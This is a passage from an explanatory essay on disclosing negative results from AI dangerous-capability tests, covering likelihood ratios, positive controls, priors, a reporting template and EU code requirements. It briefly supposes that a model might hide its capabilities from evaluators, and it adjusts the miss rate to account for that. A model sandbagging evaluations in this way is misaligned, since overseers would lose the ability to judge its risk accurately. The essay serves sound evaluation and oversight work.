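All these methods bound the rate of harm only under the conditions of the test, so the assessor still needs evidence about elicitation, whether that evidence goes into a prior, an error rate or a safety margin.

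### What to publish with a result

Readers can apply their own prior if the developer publishes the likelihood ratio and the evidence behind it. An invented disclosure might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis | The model can complete at least 50% of a named family of intrusion tasks, with stated tools and effort |
| Result | Negative |
| Positive controls | The test flagged 18 of 20 |
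| Models known to lack the capability | The test flagged 1 of 20 |
| Overlap with earlier evidence | New tasks, but the same prompts as in the predecessor's test |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.15 |

If all error rates were equally plausible beforehand, the estimated miss rate is 3/22 and the estimated specificity is 20/22, and dividing them gives 0.15. The developer can then publish the highest prior at which the negative result would support release:

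| Reader's loss ratio | Highest prior that permits release |
|---|---|
| 10 | 40% |
| 100 | 6% |
| 1,000 | 0.7% |

A reader who thinks the new model hides its capability better than the controls did can raise the miss rate. At a miss rate of 30%, the likelihood ratio is 0.33, and with L = 100 the highest prior falls to about 3%. The line on overlap also matters, because a reader whose prior already reflects the predecessor's results should update less than the stand-alone ratio suggests.

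Kaur proposes a fuller template for clean red-team results. For each category of harm, the developer would report the exact numbers of trials and failures, what counts as one trial, how many responses it sampled per prompt, and how strongly those responses were correlated. It would also report the detection rates, the likelihood ratio, and the loss ratio and prior odds behind its standard of evidence. It would choose in advance the smallest effect worth detecting. Developers should already have nearly all of this information, but in Kaur's preliminary review of nine disclosures, only one result included both an exact numerator and denominator for a rate of harm.

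Developers should also explain what their margins of error cover. OpenAI warns that the 95% intervals in the ChatGPT agent card leave out some of the variation between problems, so they can be too narrow.

The EU code already requires some of these details. According to Zacherl, the report to the AI Office must include all relevant evaluation results, how the company elicited and scored the model's performance, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. It must also explain the safety margin and the foreseeable conditions under which the case for release would no longer hold.

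The code comes close to requiring a prior. In its risk framework, a company must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier its models have reached so far. The estimate can be a probability distribution and can draw on surveys and forecasts shared with other companies. A company that forecast a 30% chance of reaching the next tier by its next release would have recorded a prior before testing that model.

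The AI Office gets the full report, but the code doesn't require error rates, so the office might still have to ask the company how often the test detected its positive controls. Most readers will see much less, since any public summary only has to describe the results at a high level.
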